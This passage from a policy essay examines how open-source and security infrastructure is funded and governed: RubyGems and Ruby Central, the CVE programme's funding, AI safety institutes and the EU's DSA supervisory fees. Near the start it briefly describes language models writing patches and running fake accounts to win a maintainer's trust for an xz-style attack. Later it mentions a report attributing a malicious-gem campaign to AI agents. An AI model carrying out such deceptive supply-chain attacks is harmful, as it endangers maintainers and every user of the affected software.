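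AI could take over more of the repair work. Athena, a coalition of about two dozen companies, had produced more than 2,000 patches from over 20,000 findings by late June, and it merges duplicate reports before maintainers see them, according to SC Media's *New coalition aims to streamline open source bug fixes* (2026). But someone who understands the software still has to review each patch. *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, tested two models from earlier in 2026 on repairing six complex vulnerabilities. The models seldom fixed a vulnerability completely without changing how the rest of the program worked. Newer models may do better, and simpler flaws are easier to fix, but a maintainer who accepted such patches without reading them would be taking a serious risk.

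AI may also make another attack like the one on xz Utils easier. Techdirt warns that language models can write hundreds of useful patches, like those that made Jia Tan look trustworthy, and can run fake accounts to wear a maintainer down. A maintainer with a long queue of real vulnerabilities to fix would have more reason than Collin did to accept help from a capable stranger.

Maintainers will soon have less time as well. From January 2027, Anthropic will shorten its wait before publishing a flaw it has reported from 90 days to 30 for high- and critical-severity flaws, and to 45 for others. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) explains that other people's models are increasingly likely to find the same flaw, so keeping it secret for three months no longer protects users. This is a good reason, and the rise in duplicate findings is consistent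 with it. Anthropic admits that the change may put more pressure on maintainers, and promises to include a patch where it can, to agree on a pace before sending many reports to one project, and to allow longer for some flaws that cannot be fixed quickly. But the company that supplies the free help also sets the deadline, and 30 days gives a volunteer with a full-time job about four weekends to work on a fix.

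## RubyGems and its largest sponsor

After a maintainer fixes a flaw, the corrected version still has to reach the software's users. It often does so through a package registry, the central service from which programmers download shared code for one language. RubyGems.org has been the main registry for Ruby packages, called gems, since about 2010, according to *A brief history of RubyGems.org* (Brockmeier, 2025).

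Installing a gem means running someone else's code, so the registry's staff remove malicious gems, protect publishers' accounts and control who may publish under an existing name. In August 2025, they removed dozens of gems that had been stealing login details. They also require owners of the most popular gems to log in with more than a password. Administrators can change a gem's owners, reset a user's login details or withdraw a release, and an attacker with the same access could put malicious code into thousands of programs.

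Ruby Central, an American nonprofit founded in 2001 to run conferences, operates the registry. In 2021 it merged with Ruby Together, a nonprofit that the programmer André Arko had founded to pay for work on Ruby's shared tools. The most important of these tools are RubyGems, which installs gems, and Bundler, which works out which gem versions a program needs.

### The loss of Sidekiq

*The RubyGems.org takeover* (Brockmeier, 2025) reports that the budget for this work was $1.4 million in 2025 and that by June Ruby Central had not raised enough to cover it. Grants, which were running out, provided about 62% of the funding. Members and corporate sponsors provided another 23%, and the rest was donated services.

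One major sponsor, Sidekiq, sells software for running background tasks and had pledged $250,000. Another, the e-commerce company Shopify, had promised $1 million over four years from 2022, which also averages $250,000 a year, or 18% of the 2025 budget.

Sidekiq withdrew its pledge after Ruby Central invited David Heinemeier Hansson, who created the web framework Ruby on Rails, to speak at a conference in July 2025. Hansson's views on subjects other than Ruby had alienated many programmers, and Sidekiq's creator, Mike Perham, said the community could not tolerate hateful people as leaders. Perham had endorsed Ruby Central's work as fundamental in the organization's 2024 prospectus for donors. Sidekiq still needed the registry but could keep using it without paying.

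In June, while still counting on Sidekiq's money, Ruby Central planned to cut monthly spending on maintenance and on-call engineers from $22,000 to $12,000. The cut would save $120,000 a year, less than half of what Sidekiq later withdrew.

Programmer Joel Drapper wrote in *Shopify, pulling strings at Ruby Central, forces Bundler and RubyGems takeover* that the loss left Ruby Central almost entirely dependent on Shopify. That overstates Shopify's share of the whole budget but may be nearly true of sponsorship. If the funding shares applied to the 2025 budget, members and sponsors supplied about $320,000, and Shopify's average payment would be more than three quarters of that.

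### How the maintainers lost access

The most detailed account of what followed is the *RubyGems Fracture Incident Report* (2026) by Richard Schneeman, who joined Ruby Central's open-source committee a month after the events. He interviewed participants and checked their statements against messages and access logs.

Arko had resigned as a paid adviser in June over Hansson's invitation, but he was still a backup on-call engineer, earning about $50,000 a year through his consultancy. When Ruby Central moved to cut that post, he offered to do the work free in exchange for the registry's download logs, which include users' IP addresses. Ruby Central said this raised ethical and legal problems. Arko said he wanted information about companies, not individuals. In late August he announced rv, a tool that might one day replace RubyGems and Bundler. He was building it with Samuel Giddins, who was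 leaving his job as Ruby Central's security engineer.

Ruby Central wanted to end both men's access to the registry, but its director of open source, Marty Haught, did not have the authority to do it. Five people, including Arko and Giddins, controlled the GitHub account that held the code. The account also held private files for running the registry, and members of certain teams within it could install new code on the registry's servers.

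On 9 September Haught asked another of the five, Hiroshi Shibata, to change the permissions. Shibata gave Haught top-level control and reduced the access of Arko, Giddins and a third maintainer, Martin Emde. Shibata had acted sooner than Haught intended and restored their access a week later, but Haught kept his top-level control. At a meeting on 17 September, four maintainers told Haught they rejected this. Emde had meanwhile proposed written rules under which maintainers would vote on removing one another.

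The next day Ruby Central's board decided to revoke Arko's and Giddins's access to the servers and their right to change the code. Haught then accidentally removed four people from the GitHub account, including Emde and David Rodríguez, Bundler's most prolific contributor. They could return only by accepting new invitations. A colleague invited Emde back that evening, but Shibata cancelled the invitation 14 minutes later. Rodríguez declined his invitation.

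Ellen Dash, another maintainer who lost access, publicly called the events a "hostile takeover" on 19 September. Josef Šimánek, who had helped remove the malicious gems in August, still had access but gave it up in protest.

That day, Ruby Central explained the changes in *Strengthening the Stewardship of RubyGems and Bundler* (2025), citing a recent rise in attacks on shared software and its duty to protect the registry. It said it would hold administrative access temporarily while it wrote new rules. A month later, it said it had accidentally interrupted one active maintainer's access. Schneeman later acknowledged that expelling all four had been a mistake and that Ruby Central had no written procedure for removing anyone.

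### Whether a sponsor demanded it

Drapper alleged that Shopify had threatened to withdraw its funding unless Ruby Central took full control of the code, and had insisted that Arko be excluded. Most of his evidence came from unnamed sources. Rodríguez wrote that he had been told Ruby Central would remove maintainers to keep Shopify's money, and Arko told Brockmeier that he had heard directly that corporate sponsors required his removal. Rodríguez and Arko both had a grievance, and neither published a message from a sponsor.

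In *Source of Truth Update* (2025), Ruby Central denied that any sponsor had set a deadline or taken part in the decision, and said that its board had followed an internal timetable. Jean Boussier, a former Shopify employee, defended the company. Two former colleagues had assured him that Shopify never threatened to pull its funding or refuse to renew it. Boussier had left mainly because of friction with Shopify's chief executive, so he had little reason to protect the company's leaders, but his information was second-hand.

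A public statement by one board member, Freedom Dumlao, is harder to reconcile with Ruby Central's denial. He wrote that Ruby Central had to put controls in place by a deadline "or lose the funding that we use to keep those things online", but he did not name a sponsor. His statement documents what one member believed when he voted, but not who led him to believe it.

Ruby Central had its own reasons to remove Arko. On 26 August, Haught told colleagues that he was already planning to speed up Arko's removal. That was nine days before the conference where, according to one of Drapper's sources, Ruby Central received a funding proposal that depended on removing maintainers. Schneeman interviewed five people who attended a meeting there and concluded that the outcome would have been the same without the meeting. But Drapper's sources said Shopify had been pressing for Arko's removal for some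 time, and Haught's message does not rule that out. The message also does not explain why the board acted before it understood which permissions it needed to change.

Shopify also had influence through its staff. Ufuk Kayserilioglu worked for Shopify and sat on both Ruby Central's board and its open-source committee. On the evening of 18 September, Shibata gave him top-level access to the GitHub account, and he removed more people from the account's teams. Drapper reported that Shopify engineers had also joined a new on-call rota to cover for the maintainers. An employee who volunteers for a nonprofit may act on his own judgement, so this does not show that Shopify gave an order.

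Ruby Central most plausibly wanted Arko out for its own reasons and hurried because it was worried about money. It had just lost a large sponsor over a decision that sponsor disliked. Even if Shopify made no threat, the directors could have feared that it would leave too, and that fear would be enough to steer their decisions.

### The password Ruby Central did not change

Ruby Central had shut out people who maintained the code, citing security, but Arko still knew the password to the registry's root account at Amazon Web Services, which gives complete control over the servers. Ruby Central's *Rubygems.org AWS Root Access Event* says that staff removed his access to the shared password store but did not change the root password.

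About ten hours after Ruby Central told Arko that his access had ended, someone used the root account to change its password and reduce the privileges of authorised staff. Ruby Central did not notice for eleven days. On 30 September Arko told Haught by email that his access had been "uninterrupted" since 18 September (email reproduced in Arko, 2025). Drapper published the story with screenshots seven minutes later, and Ruby Central regained control within about an hour.

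Ruby Central attributed the root sessions to one unauthorised person and matched the last one to a screenshot that Drapper's post credited to Arko. Arko said he had acted to defend the service and had taken no data. Ruby Central found no evidence of harm to users. But an independent audit was inconclusive because logs were missing, according to a summary in daily.dev's *A Message from the Ruby Central Board*.

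The episode supports part of each side's case. A departing contractor with the master password was the kind of risk Ruby Central had said it wanted to remove. But the maintainers had warned that Ruby Central could not run the registry safely without them, and Ruby Central had overlooked the most powerful account it owned.

### Where the code, people and money went

On 17 October 2025 Ruby's creator, Yukihiro Matsumoto, announced that the language's core team would take over RubyGems and Bundler, according to LWN (2025). Ruby Central kept the registry. Its committee had favoured moving the two tools since September, but Emde and Rodríguez told Brockmeier that nobody had consulted them.

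By then, six of the former maintainers had launched gem.coop, a service they hoped would replace RubyGems.org. At first it only copied gems from RubyGems.org and could not accept new ones, so it still depended on that registry.

In 2026 Perham gave $100,000 through a fellowship that gem.coop runs without charge. The fellowship funded eight of the more than 40 projects that applied, with grants of $2,500 to $20,000. In *Coming soon*, Perham (2026) asked other companies for another $150,000, and on 3 December he opened applications for a second $100,000 of his own, according to *2027 Gem Fellowship*. The grants support people who write Ruby code, so they do not replace the money that Sidekiq withdrew from the registry.

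That gap contributed to a crisis at Ruby Central. In spring 2026, two new board members wrote that the organization was in "real financial jeopardy" because it had relied on optimistic guesses about when money would arrive. It parted ways with its executive director and finance chief, and board members took over some of the work.

Shopify's four-year programme ended in June. According to Ruby Central's *Ruby Shield*, it helped pay for round-the-clock engineers, stronger logins and short-lived publishing credentials that are hard for a thief to reuse, and its last year produced a checklist of every access point to close when someone leaves. Ruby Central concluded that the registry should not depend on one company's generosity.

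Ruby Central's remedy is the Ruby Alliance, a group of companies that contribute money and engineers. Shopify joined after Gusto and thoughtbot, and the group has since grown to five. Ruby Central's *Shopify Joins the Ruby Alliance* does not give the size of Shopify's contribution, so one sponsor could still dominate the group. Ruby Central also has a grant from Alpha-Omega for security engineers to work on widely used gems.

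Arko (2026), in *Ruby Central's Destructive Legacy*, objects that two of Ruby Central's five board members work for Gusto and thoughtbot, and that neither the companies nor Ruby Central mentioned this when announcing the sponsorships. Resource dependence theory would predict such ties. Those who pay for a shared service can reasonably expect a say in it, but programmers need to know about that influence to judge the board's decisions. The board also chooses its own successors, so programmers cannot vote its members out.

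The registry has kept working. In May 2026 attackers flooded it with malicious gems. SecurityWeek counted more than 500, while Mend's *Inside the RubyGems Supply Chain Attack* reports tens of thousands. Staff closed new account registration while they cleaned up. A September report listed in Gridinsoft's *RubyGems May Attack* attributes the campaign to OpenAI agents.

The dispute with Arko was unresolved at the end of July. Arko said that Ruby Central was still threatening to sue him and that its lawyer had reported him to the FBI. He had offered to drop his own claims, including one over the name Bundler, if Ruby Central apologised and withdrew its threat.

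### Paying for the registry and controlling it

Ruby Central had paid for years of work on RubyGems and Bundler without settling who owned what that work depended on:

| Part of the system | Who controlled it in August 2025 | Who controlled it in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Registry servers | Ruby Central | Ruby Central |
| Root password | Two Ruby Central staff and Arko | Ruby Central |
| RubyGems and Bundler code | Five individuals | Ruby core team |
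| The name Bundler | Arko says he owned it | Still disputed in July |

Drapper argued that paying for work on an open-source project does not make the payer its owner, just as sponsoring Rails would not. Brockmeier found nothing in the agreement with Ruby Together that transferred control of the code. Ruby Central replied that both projects' descriptions had named it as their manager since the merger. Schneeman added that a Ruby Central representative had top-level GitHub access until February 2025, when Arko removed that access. These facts support a claim by Ruby Central to some access, but not to sole control.

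The maintainers said that Ruby Central could have made its own copy of the code. That would have worked for the registry's website, because Ruby Central decides which code its servers run. It would have worked less well for RubyGems and Bundler, because programmers install those tools by name. A secure copy under another name would protect few users while other people could still publish the originals. But Ruby Central ran the registry, so it could change who was allowed to publish any gem. According to Dash, it used this power to revoke the maintainers' control of both tools' packages.

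Shopify owned none of these things. When Ruby Central announced the partnership in 2022, it said Shopify's donation came with no strings and would give the company no say in decisions. Such a promise can prevent a sponsor from giving orders under the contract, but it doesn't oblige the sponsor to renew. Ruby Central could therefore own the registry and still feel pressure from a company that might stop paying for it.

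Moving the code to Ruby's core team separates it from the registry's finances, so a sponsor can no longer influence all of it through Ruby Central. The separation is incomplete because Shopify also employs many core team members, as Ruby Central noted in the same announcement.

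## The CVE programme and its single government sponsor

A package registry can deliver a corrected version of a program, but users first have to learn that the old version has a flaw. Security teams around the world rely on the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list to find out about such flaws. The US government pays for the list, and in April 2025 the contract funding it came within about a day of running out.

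### How a flaw gets its number

A CVE identifier is a unique label, made up of a year and a serial number, for a publicly known security flaw. For example, CVE-2024-43573 refers to a flaw in Windows that Microsoft fixed in 2024. Each identifier has a record that describes the flaw and lists the products and versions it affects.

MITRE, the nonprofit that turned down a grant from the FTX Future Fund, runs the programme. It authorises other organisations, called CVE Numbering Authorities, to assign numbers to flaws. There were 453 in April 2025, according to *Statement from Matt Hartman on the CVE Program*. Many are software makers that number flaws in their own products, and others are national agencies or companies that run reward schemes for bug reports. Someone who finds a flaw reports it to one of these organisations or to MITRE, and the finished record is free for anyone to use. The National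 Vulnerability Database, run by the US standards institute NIST, then adds information such as the flaw's severity.

The numbers let people and programs confirm that they are referring to the same flaw. A hospital might receive a warning from a software maker, an alert from its security scanner and a notice from a government agency. If all three carry the same CVE number, the staff know they have one problem to fix. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, compared the list to the Dewey Decimal System libraries use to classify books. Matt Tait of the security firm Corellium told KrebsOnSecurity (2025) that without the list companies would have to watch many other sources, and might install updates in the wrong order and leave hackable software running for longer.

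The CVE list becomes more useful as more people use the same numbers. That is a strong reason to have one list, but it doesn't mean one organisation should pay for it.

CISA is the only sponsor, so the programme's concentration index is 1, although the numbering authorities contribute their own staff's time. Federal records list CISA's contract with MITRE at $57.8 million, according to The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE for 11 months* (2025). KrebsOnSecurity, also using federal records, reports an award of about $40 million in the previous year. Both figures include related work under the contract, such as a catalogue of common software weakness types, as well as the CVE list.

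### April 2025

On Tuesday 15 April, MITRE vice president Yosry Barsoum warned the CVE board in a letter that the contract would expire the next day. He expected a break in service to harm national vulnerability databases, security tools and the teams that respond to attacks. The letter leaked, and MITRE told reporters that it would add no new records once the contract expired and that the website would eventually close, though old records would stay available on GitHub.

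That evening CISA used an option in the existing contract to extend it by 11 months, to 16 March 2026. CISA confirmed the extension publicly on Wednesday morning, about 17 hours after the news broke. By then, several members of the CVE board had announced a new nonprofit, the CVE Foundation, to take over the programme.

Meta had given its American fact-checkers three months' notice, but people who relied on the CVE list had roughly 36 hours, according to CyberScoop's *CVE Foundation eyes year-end launch following 11th-hour rescue of MITRE program*.

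A week later, Matt Hartman, a senior CISA official, wrote that "there was no funding issue", only a "contract administration issue" that CISA had resolved before the contract lapsed. Two facts support him. The contract already contained the option, so CISA did not have to negotiate a new agreement overnight, and the service never stopped.

Other evidence suggests that money was part of the problem. MITRE said on the Wednesday that CISA had "identified incremental funding", which implies that someone had to find the money. Pete Allor, a CVE board member and co-founder of the foundation, later said that the programme used to compete with other projects for whatever was left in CISA's budget. CISA was also facing deep cuts, and people close to the matter told KrebsOnSecurity that the programme's funding had come down to the last minute before. Most likely, CISA could afford the programme but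 had not reserved the money for it. In that case both accounts are partly right, because the programme's future was not secure even though nobody had decided to end it.

An administrative lapse of this kind can still do lasting damage. Jerry Gamblin, an expert on CVE data, compared the episode to an earlier one at the National Vulnerability Database, where a contract "just kind of expired". That lapse was still harming the database when CyberScoop wrote about it in 2025.

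### Three alternatives to one government

The scare drew attention to three projects, which would protect different parts of the system:

| Project | Who runs or would run it | Which numbers it uses |
|---|---|---|
| CVE Foundation | A nonprofit paid for by companies and several governments | The existing CVE numbers, if it could take over the programme |
| European Union Vulnerability Database | The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA | Its own, alongside CVE numbers |
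| GCVE | Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, with independent numbering authorities | Its own |

The CVE Foundation would change who funds and governs the CVE programme. Its founders had been planning it for a year before the funding scare. In 2025 Allor said that dozens of companies and four governments outside the United States had pledged support, and that the foundation could be running by December. He argued that software producers should take responsibility for the list because they make the products and fix the flaws. He also thought governments should have a say in decisions but not make them alone.

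Easterly accused the founders of secretly working to take control of the programme while still sitting on its board. She also argued that government should pay for the programme and that independent representatives of all its users should govern it. Her argument about funding matters more in the long run, because under the foundation's plan software companies would help pay for a public record of their own mistakes, and they might prefer rules that let them publish late or say little. Having dozens of companies as funders would limit each one's influence, but they would all share that interest.

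The European database would protect Europe's access to information about software flaws if MITRE stopped work. It collects advisories from software makers and national response teams as well as CVE records, so it would still have material to publish. ENISA has also launched its own identifier system, so it could label new flaws without waiting for MITRE.

GCVE goes further by letting independent authorities issue its numbers, so no single sponsor could stop the whole system by missing a payment. The disadvantage of both European schemes is that developers would have to update every tool built around CVE numbers to handle the new ones.

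Smaller countries have fewer choices. *The CVE Funding Crisis* (2025), a commentary from the Singapore research school RSIS, doubts that Singapore could build a useful list from its own research. It also doubts that the United Nations could run the list well, because the work depends heavily on companies and private researchers. It suggests that Singapore host a database copied across partner countries in Southeast Asia. Copies would keep old records available, but GitHub already does much of that, and it is harder to keep adding new records that everyone accepts.

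### What it would cost to split the list

If several lists used different numbers, someone would have to work out which entries described the same flaw. Matching k lists directly with one another takes k(k − 1) ÷ 2 sets of matches, or one for two lists and ten for five. Using one of the five as a common list would reduce the ten sets to four, but everyone would again depend on a single list.

The matches would also contain mistakes. Suppose two lists each recorded the same 100,000 flaws in a year, and their staff matched 98% of them correctly. The other 2,000 would each appear as two separate flaws or be matched to the wrong one. A company might then waste time looking for a flaw it had already fixed or, worse, mark a dangerous flaw as fixed because the record pointed to a different one.

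Ben Edwards, a researcher at the security company Bitsight, expected "a huge fracturing" if CISA and MITRE withdrew, because so many groups would try to fill the gap. Even well-meaning groups could leave defenders with several incompatible lists. The risk would be greatest just after a sudden failure, before anyone had time to agree on a successor.

Regulation could also cause a gradual split. CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) describes reported discussions about amending the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for digital products, to refer to an identifier managed by ENISA instead of CVE. A company selling software in Europe and America might then have to track two numbers for each flaw. Some Europeans are uneasy about sending technical data directly to a body funded by the US government. ENISA says it remains committed to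 the CVE programme.

A backup can avoid splitting the numbering system. The security company VulnCheck reserved blocks of CVE numbers in case the programme faltered, which would let it keep numbering flaws for a while in the series everyone already uses. It would run out of numbers unless someone took over the programme itself.

### The contract of 2026

The extension was due to end on 16 March 2026. On 21 January the CVE board learned that there would be "no funding cliff in March" and that planning extended well beyond that month. CISA and MITRE had renegotiated the contract.

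The more important change may be in CISA's budget. Allor said he understood that the programme had moved from competing for leftover money to a budget line that CISA would definitely fund. If he is right, the move fixes the weakness that probably caused the trouble in 2025. But his account is second-hand, and CISA has said publicly only that the programme was "fully funded".

The contract is largely secret, even from the board. A person close to the programme called it "a mystery contract with a mystery number". One board member asked for the contract at several meetings, and MITRE refused, citing legal protections. A Freedom of Information Act request had gone unanswered by March.

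In 2025, press reports used federal records to give the contract's value and the date the extension would end. CSO Online's account of the new contract gives neither. A later expiry date is an improvement, but the people who depend on the list need to know the date to prepare for it.

The board has little power to insist on an answer, because it mainly advises and MITRE makes the final decisions about how the programme runs. The new contract weakened the case for replacing this arrangement quickly. By March 2026 the CVE Foundation was reconsidering its next steps, and Allor asked, "Why wrestle the horse to the ground when I can use it bridled?"

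### The proposal to write the programme into law

In June 2026 members of Congress prepared to write the programme into law through the annual defence bill, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program*. Representatives Ramirez and Whitesides introduced the proposal as Amendment 812. Tod Beardsley, a CVE board member and former CISA official, explained its terms in a post for his employer, the security company runZero (2026).

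The amendment would move responsibility for running the programme from MITRE to CISA. A new board of at most 15 members would replace the current one, which has 21 full members and three liaisons. CISA's director would appoint the rotating members after considering recommendations from Congress, industry, universities and others. The director could remove members only for specific causes, such as neglect of duty. At least five of the first rotating members would have to come from the existing board.

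The amendment would let any money Congress provides for the programme remain available until spent, instead of expiring at the end of a fiscal year. It would also let CISA accept voluntary contributions from abroad. These changes would make a gap between contracts less likely. But Congress would still have to provide the money, and foreign governments might not want to pay for a programme that an American agency controls.

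Beardsley, who could lose his seat, liked much of the proposal. He wanted a board with enough authority to make the programme's operator improve its website and data. He also worried that making CVE explicitly an American government programme would encourage other countries to build their own lists, but he noted that they cooperate readily with NASA and NOAA, the US weather and oceans agency. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a list of unfixed flaws is more sensitive than a weather forecast, and a government could use the flaws to attack others.

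DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* that officials warned Congress in August against rules that could limit the programme's ability to adapt. The concern is reasonable while AI is rapidly increasing the number of reported flaws. The amendment would also require a ten-year modernisation plan, and Beardsley doubted that problems of scale could wait that long. But the freedom to adapt also allowed CISA to let the contract nearly expire. Congress could require CISA to fund the programme and give early notice of any change without fixing the size of the board or the format of the records.

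On 30 June the House rejected the rule that would have allowed debate on the defence bill, so members did not vote on Amendment 812 then. *House passes FY27 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), from Speaker Johnson's office, reports that the House passed its version of the bill on 22 July. The Record's *Extension of CISA 2015 info-sharing protections passes* reports that the vote was 216 to 212 and that Democrats had stalled the Senate's bill in a dispute over the war with Iran. The Senate's draft had no CVE provision when Beardsley wrote, so the proposal's survival was likely to depend on negotiations between the two chambers.

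The House Armed Services Committee released the final text of the FY2027 NDAA on 8 December (Smith, 2026, *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*). Neither chamber had yet passed it, and it remains unclear whether negotiators included the CVE proposal. The programme still depends on CISA's contract with MITRE.

### A plan for better records

On 23 September 2026 CISA published a plan for what it calls a "Quality Era", covering the CVE programme's governance, participation by the software community, the technical systems behind the list, and the content of the records. More than 67,000 new records had appeared that year by mid-September. Experts told O'Flaherty (*CISA's CVE program shake-up*, 2026) that this volume was the main reason for the changes.

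The specialists interviewed in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) supported the plan's aims but doubted parts of it. Tom Alrich, who works on software identifiers, said the plan ignored the programme's most important problem. A growing share of new records lack a machine-readable identifier for the affected product, so a scanner may not connect a flaw with the software it is checking. Caitlin Condon of VulnCheck said that CISA could already measure many of the plan's suggested signs of success but did not publish the results.

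Those results would help people judge CISA as a sponsor. A patron can keep paying while the work gets worse, so a renewed contract would not show that the work is still good. Chris Butera, a CISA official, said the agency would sustain the programme "just as we've done for more than 25 years without fail". The list has survived, but the promise does not bind a future director or Congress.

### Whether the dependence remains

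The new contract removed the March 2026 deadline and, if Allor is right about the budget, made another accidental lapse less likely. It did not add a funder, so the concentration index is still 1, and a protected line in CISA's budget is only as secure as that budget. By March 2026 CISA had been through budget cuts, staff losses and more than a year without a Senate-confirmed director. *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (Matishak, 2026) reports that on 8 December the House introduced a stopgap bill to keep the government open until 19 March 2027.

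A law would make it harder for CISA to drop the programme, but laws can lapse too. The 2015 act that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats has expired a few times in two years, as Matishak notes, because Congress kept renewing it for short periods. Amendment 812 would also give CISA, the only sponsor, more control over the board, so it could make the funding steadier while making the programme more dependent on the agency.

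The programme would be somewhat easier to replace now than in April 2025. The EU has a working database with its own identifiers, Luxembourg's scheme can also issue numbers, and the CVE Foundation's founders have spent more than two years thinking about how to run a successor. But these groups haven't agreed on who would take over, and if CISA withdrew suddenly, each could start its own replacement. CISA and MITRE could reduce that danger with little effort by publishing the contract's end date, promising several months' notice, and naming in advance who may continue the existing series of numbers.

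## Public oversight bodies: yearly budgets and levies on industry

The CVE programme depends on a government contract. Other public oversight bodies get their money from taxes, as the British and American AI institutes do, or from levies, which regulated companies must by law pay towards the cost of supervising them. The regulators of online platforms in the European Union and the United Kingdom charge levies.

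### Two AI institutes and two changes of government

Britain and the United States each founded an AI safety institute in late 2023 to test advanced models. By mid-2025 both countries had new governments, and each had renamed its institute.

In February 2025 Britain's Labour government turned the AI Safety Institute into the AI Security Institute and told it to concentrate on dangers such as cyberattacks and weapons, and to leave out bias and freedom of speech. Supporters argued that security had always been a key focus, according to Improve the News' *UK*. That is a fair description of its work testing dangerous capabilities, but the government still narrowed the institute's mandate.

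The institute's budget has been more stable than its task. The institute is a directorate of the science department, DSIT, and the government's 2025 spending review gave it £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. DSIT plans to give it £66 million in 2025/26 and then £60 million a year until 2029/30. Few of the charities described earlier can plan that far ahead. But with 2% annual inflation, the last £60 million would buy about 16% less than the £66 million did. And because the institute is part of a department, a minister can change its task again without a new law.

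In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is part of NIST, the standards institute that also runs the National Vulnerability Database. CAISI still tests models for national security risks. It also acts as the AI industry's main contact in government, assesses rival countries' models and opposes foreign rules that the administration considers burdensome.

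Congress gave CAISI "up to $10,000,000" for the 2026 fiscal year, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in Commerce Justice and Science bill*. That is a maximum, while the same document reports a minimum of $55 million ("no less than") for NIST's AI research as a whole. Granted AI's *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*, an article on a commercial site about research grants, reports that CAISI also received $10 million in each of the two previous years. If so, the new administration changed the institute's name and purpose, but its budget did not change.

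NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, has fared worse. The administration asked for a $325 million cut to NIST for 2026, while a House panel proposed an increase of nearly $123 million, according to MeriTalk. The final law raised NIST's main research account by $392 million. However, NIST's *Budget updates and discussion* shows that outside projects chosen by members of Congress took $405 million of that account, and funding for NIST's own laboratory programmes fell from $857 million to $844 million.

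For 2027 the administration wants to raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million and cut the laboratory programmes to $729 million. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress in January 2026 that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to write CAISI into law, thinks it probably needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Other members asked for full funding in *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026).

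This support doesn't guarantee the increase. Stopgap bills, like the one before the House in December 2026, usually hold agencies to the previous year's spending, so CAISI may have to wait for its $28 million even though hardly anyone in Washington has objected to it.

### How the Digital Services Act divides the bill

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law under which the European Commission fined X, also makes the largest platforms and search engines pay the Commission for supervising them. The Commission designates services for this regime if at least 10% of the EU's population, or about 45 million people, use them each month. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, lists the annual fee among the duties of designated services, alongside risk assessments and independent audits.

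The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/1127* (2023) sets out the calculation. The Commission first estimates what supervision will cost in the following year. It then divides that amount among the designated services in proportion to their monthly users in the EU. A service that joined the regime partway through the year counts only for the days on which the rules applied to it. In symbols, if C is the estimated cost, U a service's user score and T the fraction of the year, then:

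service's first share = C × (U × T) ÷ (sum of U × T for all services)

A cap then limits each provider's fee to 0.05% of its corporate group's worldwide profit in the previous financial year. The Commission divides any amount above a provider's cap among the providers still below theirs, again in proportion to users. If that pushes another provider over its cap, the Commission repeats the step.

Suppose supervision will cost €50 million and four invented companies each run one service all year:

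| Company | EU users | First share | Worldwide profit | Cap | Final fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 million | €20 million | €80 billion | €40 million | €25.6 million |
| B | 150 million | €15 million | €36 billion | €18 million | €18 million |
| C | 100 million | €10 million | None (a loss) | €0 | €0 |
| D | 50 million | €5 million | €20 billion | €10 million | €6.4 million |

Company C made a loss, so its cap is zero and the other three have to cover its €10 million. Splitting that in proportion to their users adds €5 million to A's bill, €3.75 million to B's and €1.25 million to D's. B would then owe €18.75 million, which is €0.75 million above its cap, so A and D split the excess. The four caps add up to €68 million, so the levy could not cover any supervision costs above that amount.

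In the first year, Google owed €22 million, Meta about €11 million and TikTok's owner €3.9 million, according to Techzine's *X and Amazon pay approximately no supervisory fee for European DSA*. X, Amazon and Snapchat owed almost nothing because they made little or no profit. Meta complained that loss-making companies pay nothing, even if they have many users and create a lot of work for regulators. X is an example, since the Commission began investigating it in December 2023.

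The trade association CCIA (2023) had already asked the Commission not to charge companies for amounts above other companies' caps. The Commission replied in the notes to *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 2.3.2023* (2023), the version it sent to governments, that the DSA itself required the fees to cover the full cost and tied the cap to a provider's ability to pay. Meta's complaint is therefore about the law that Parliament and governments passed. The complaint is reasonable, because profit is a poor guide to how much supervision a platform needs.

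On the first year's total of about €45 million, the concentration index is a little over 0.3 and the effective number of funders is about three. This concentration is much less worrying than it would be for a charity, because Google cannot withdraw its €22 million in protest at an investigation. A company that fails to pay owes interest, and one that does not submit its accounts loses the benefit of the cap.

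The total rose to €58.2 million in the second year, according to PYMNTS's *A Drop in the Bucket* (2025). According to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), the total for the third year was €54.8 million, and every company, including those suing over the fee, paid by the deadline of 31 December 2025.

The Commission had more trouble spending the money than collecting it. Its supervision in 2025 cost €42.6 million, leaving €15.7 million, or 27% of what it had charged, to offset a later year's bill. It recruited 80 people that year, but later than planned, and the equivalent of about 138 full-time staff worked on tasks the fee covers. A levy can secure the budget for enforcement well before the regulator has hired the staff to do it. Even so, at the same average cost, CAISI's $10 million would pay for fewer than half as many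 staff, with nothing left for computing.

### The court rulings of September 2025

On 10 September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the Commission's decisions setting the 2023 fees for Meta and TikTok. The court objected to how the Commission had adopted its method for counting users.

Companies count their users in different ways, and some keep their figures confidential, so the Commission made its own estimates using data from two analytics firms, SensorTower and Similarweb. The General Court accepted this in *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025), reasoning that it makes sense to measure all services in the same way because the fee depends on each service's users relative to the others'. Overcounting every service's users by 10% would not change any company's share, but overcounting only TikTok's would make TikTok overpay.

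But the Commission had put this method in an annex to each company's bill. The judges held that counting users was an essential part of setting the fee, so the method belonged in a delegated act, a type of secondary law that the European Parliament and national governments can block. Because this point decided the case, the court did not rule on TikTok's other arguments, including its objection to the cap.

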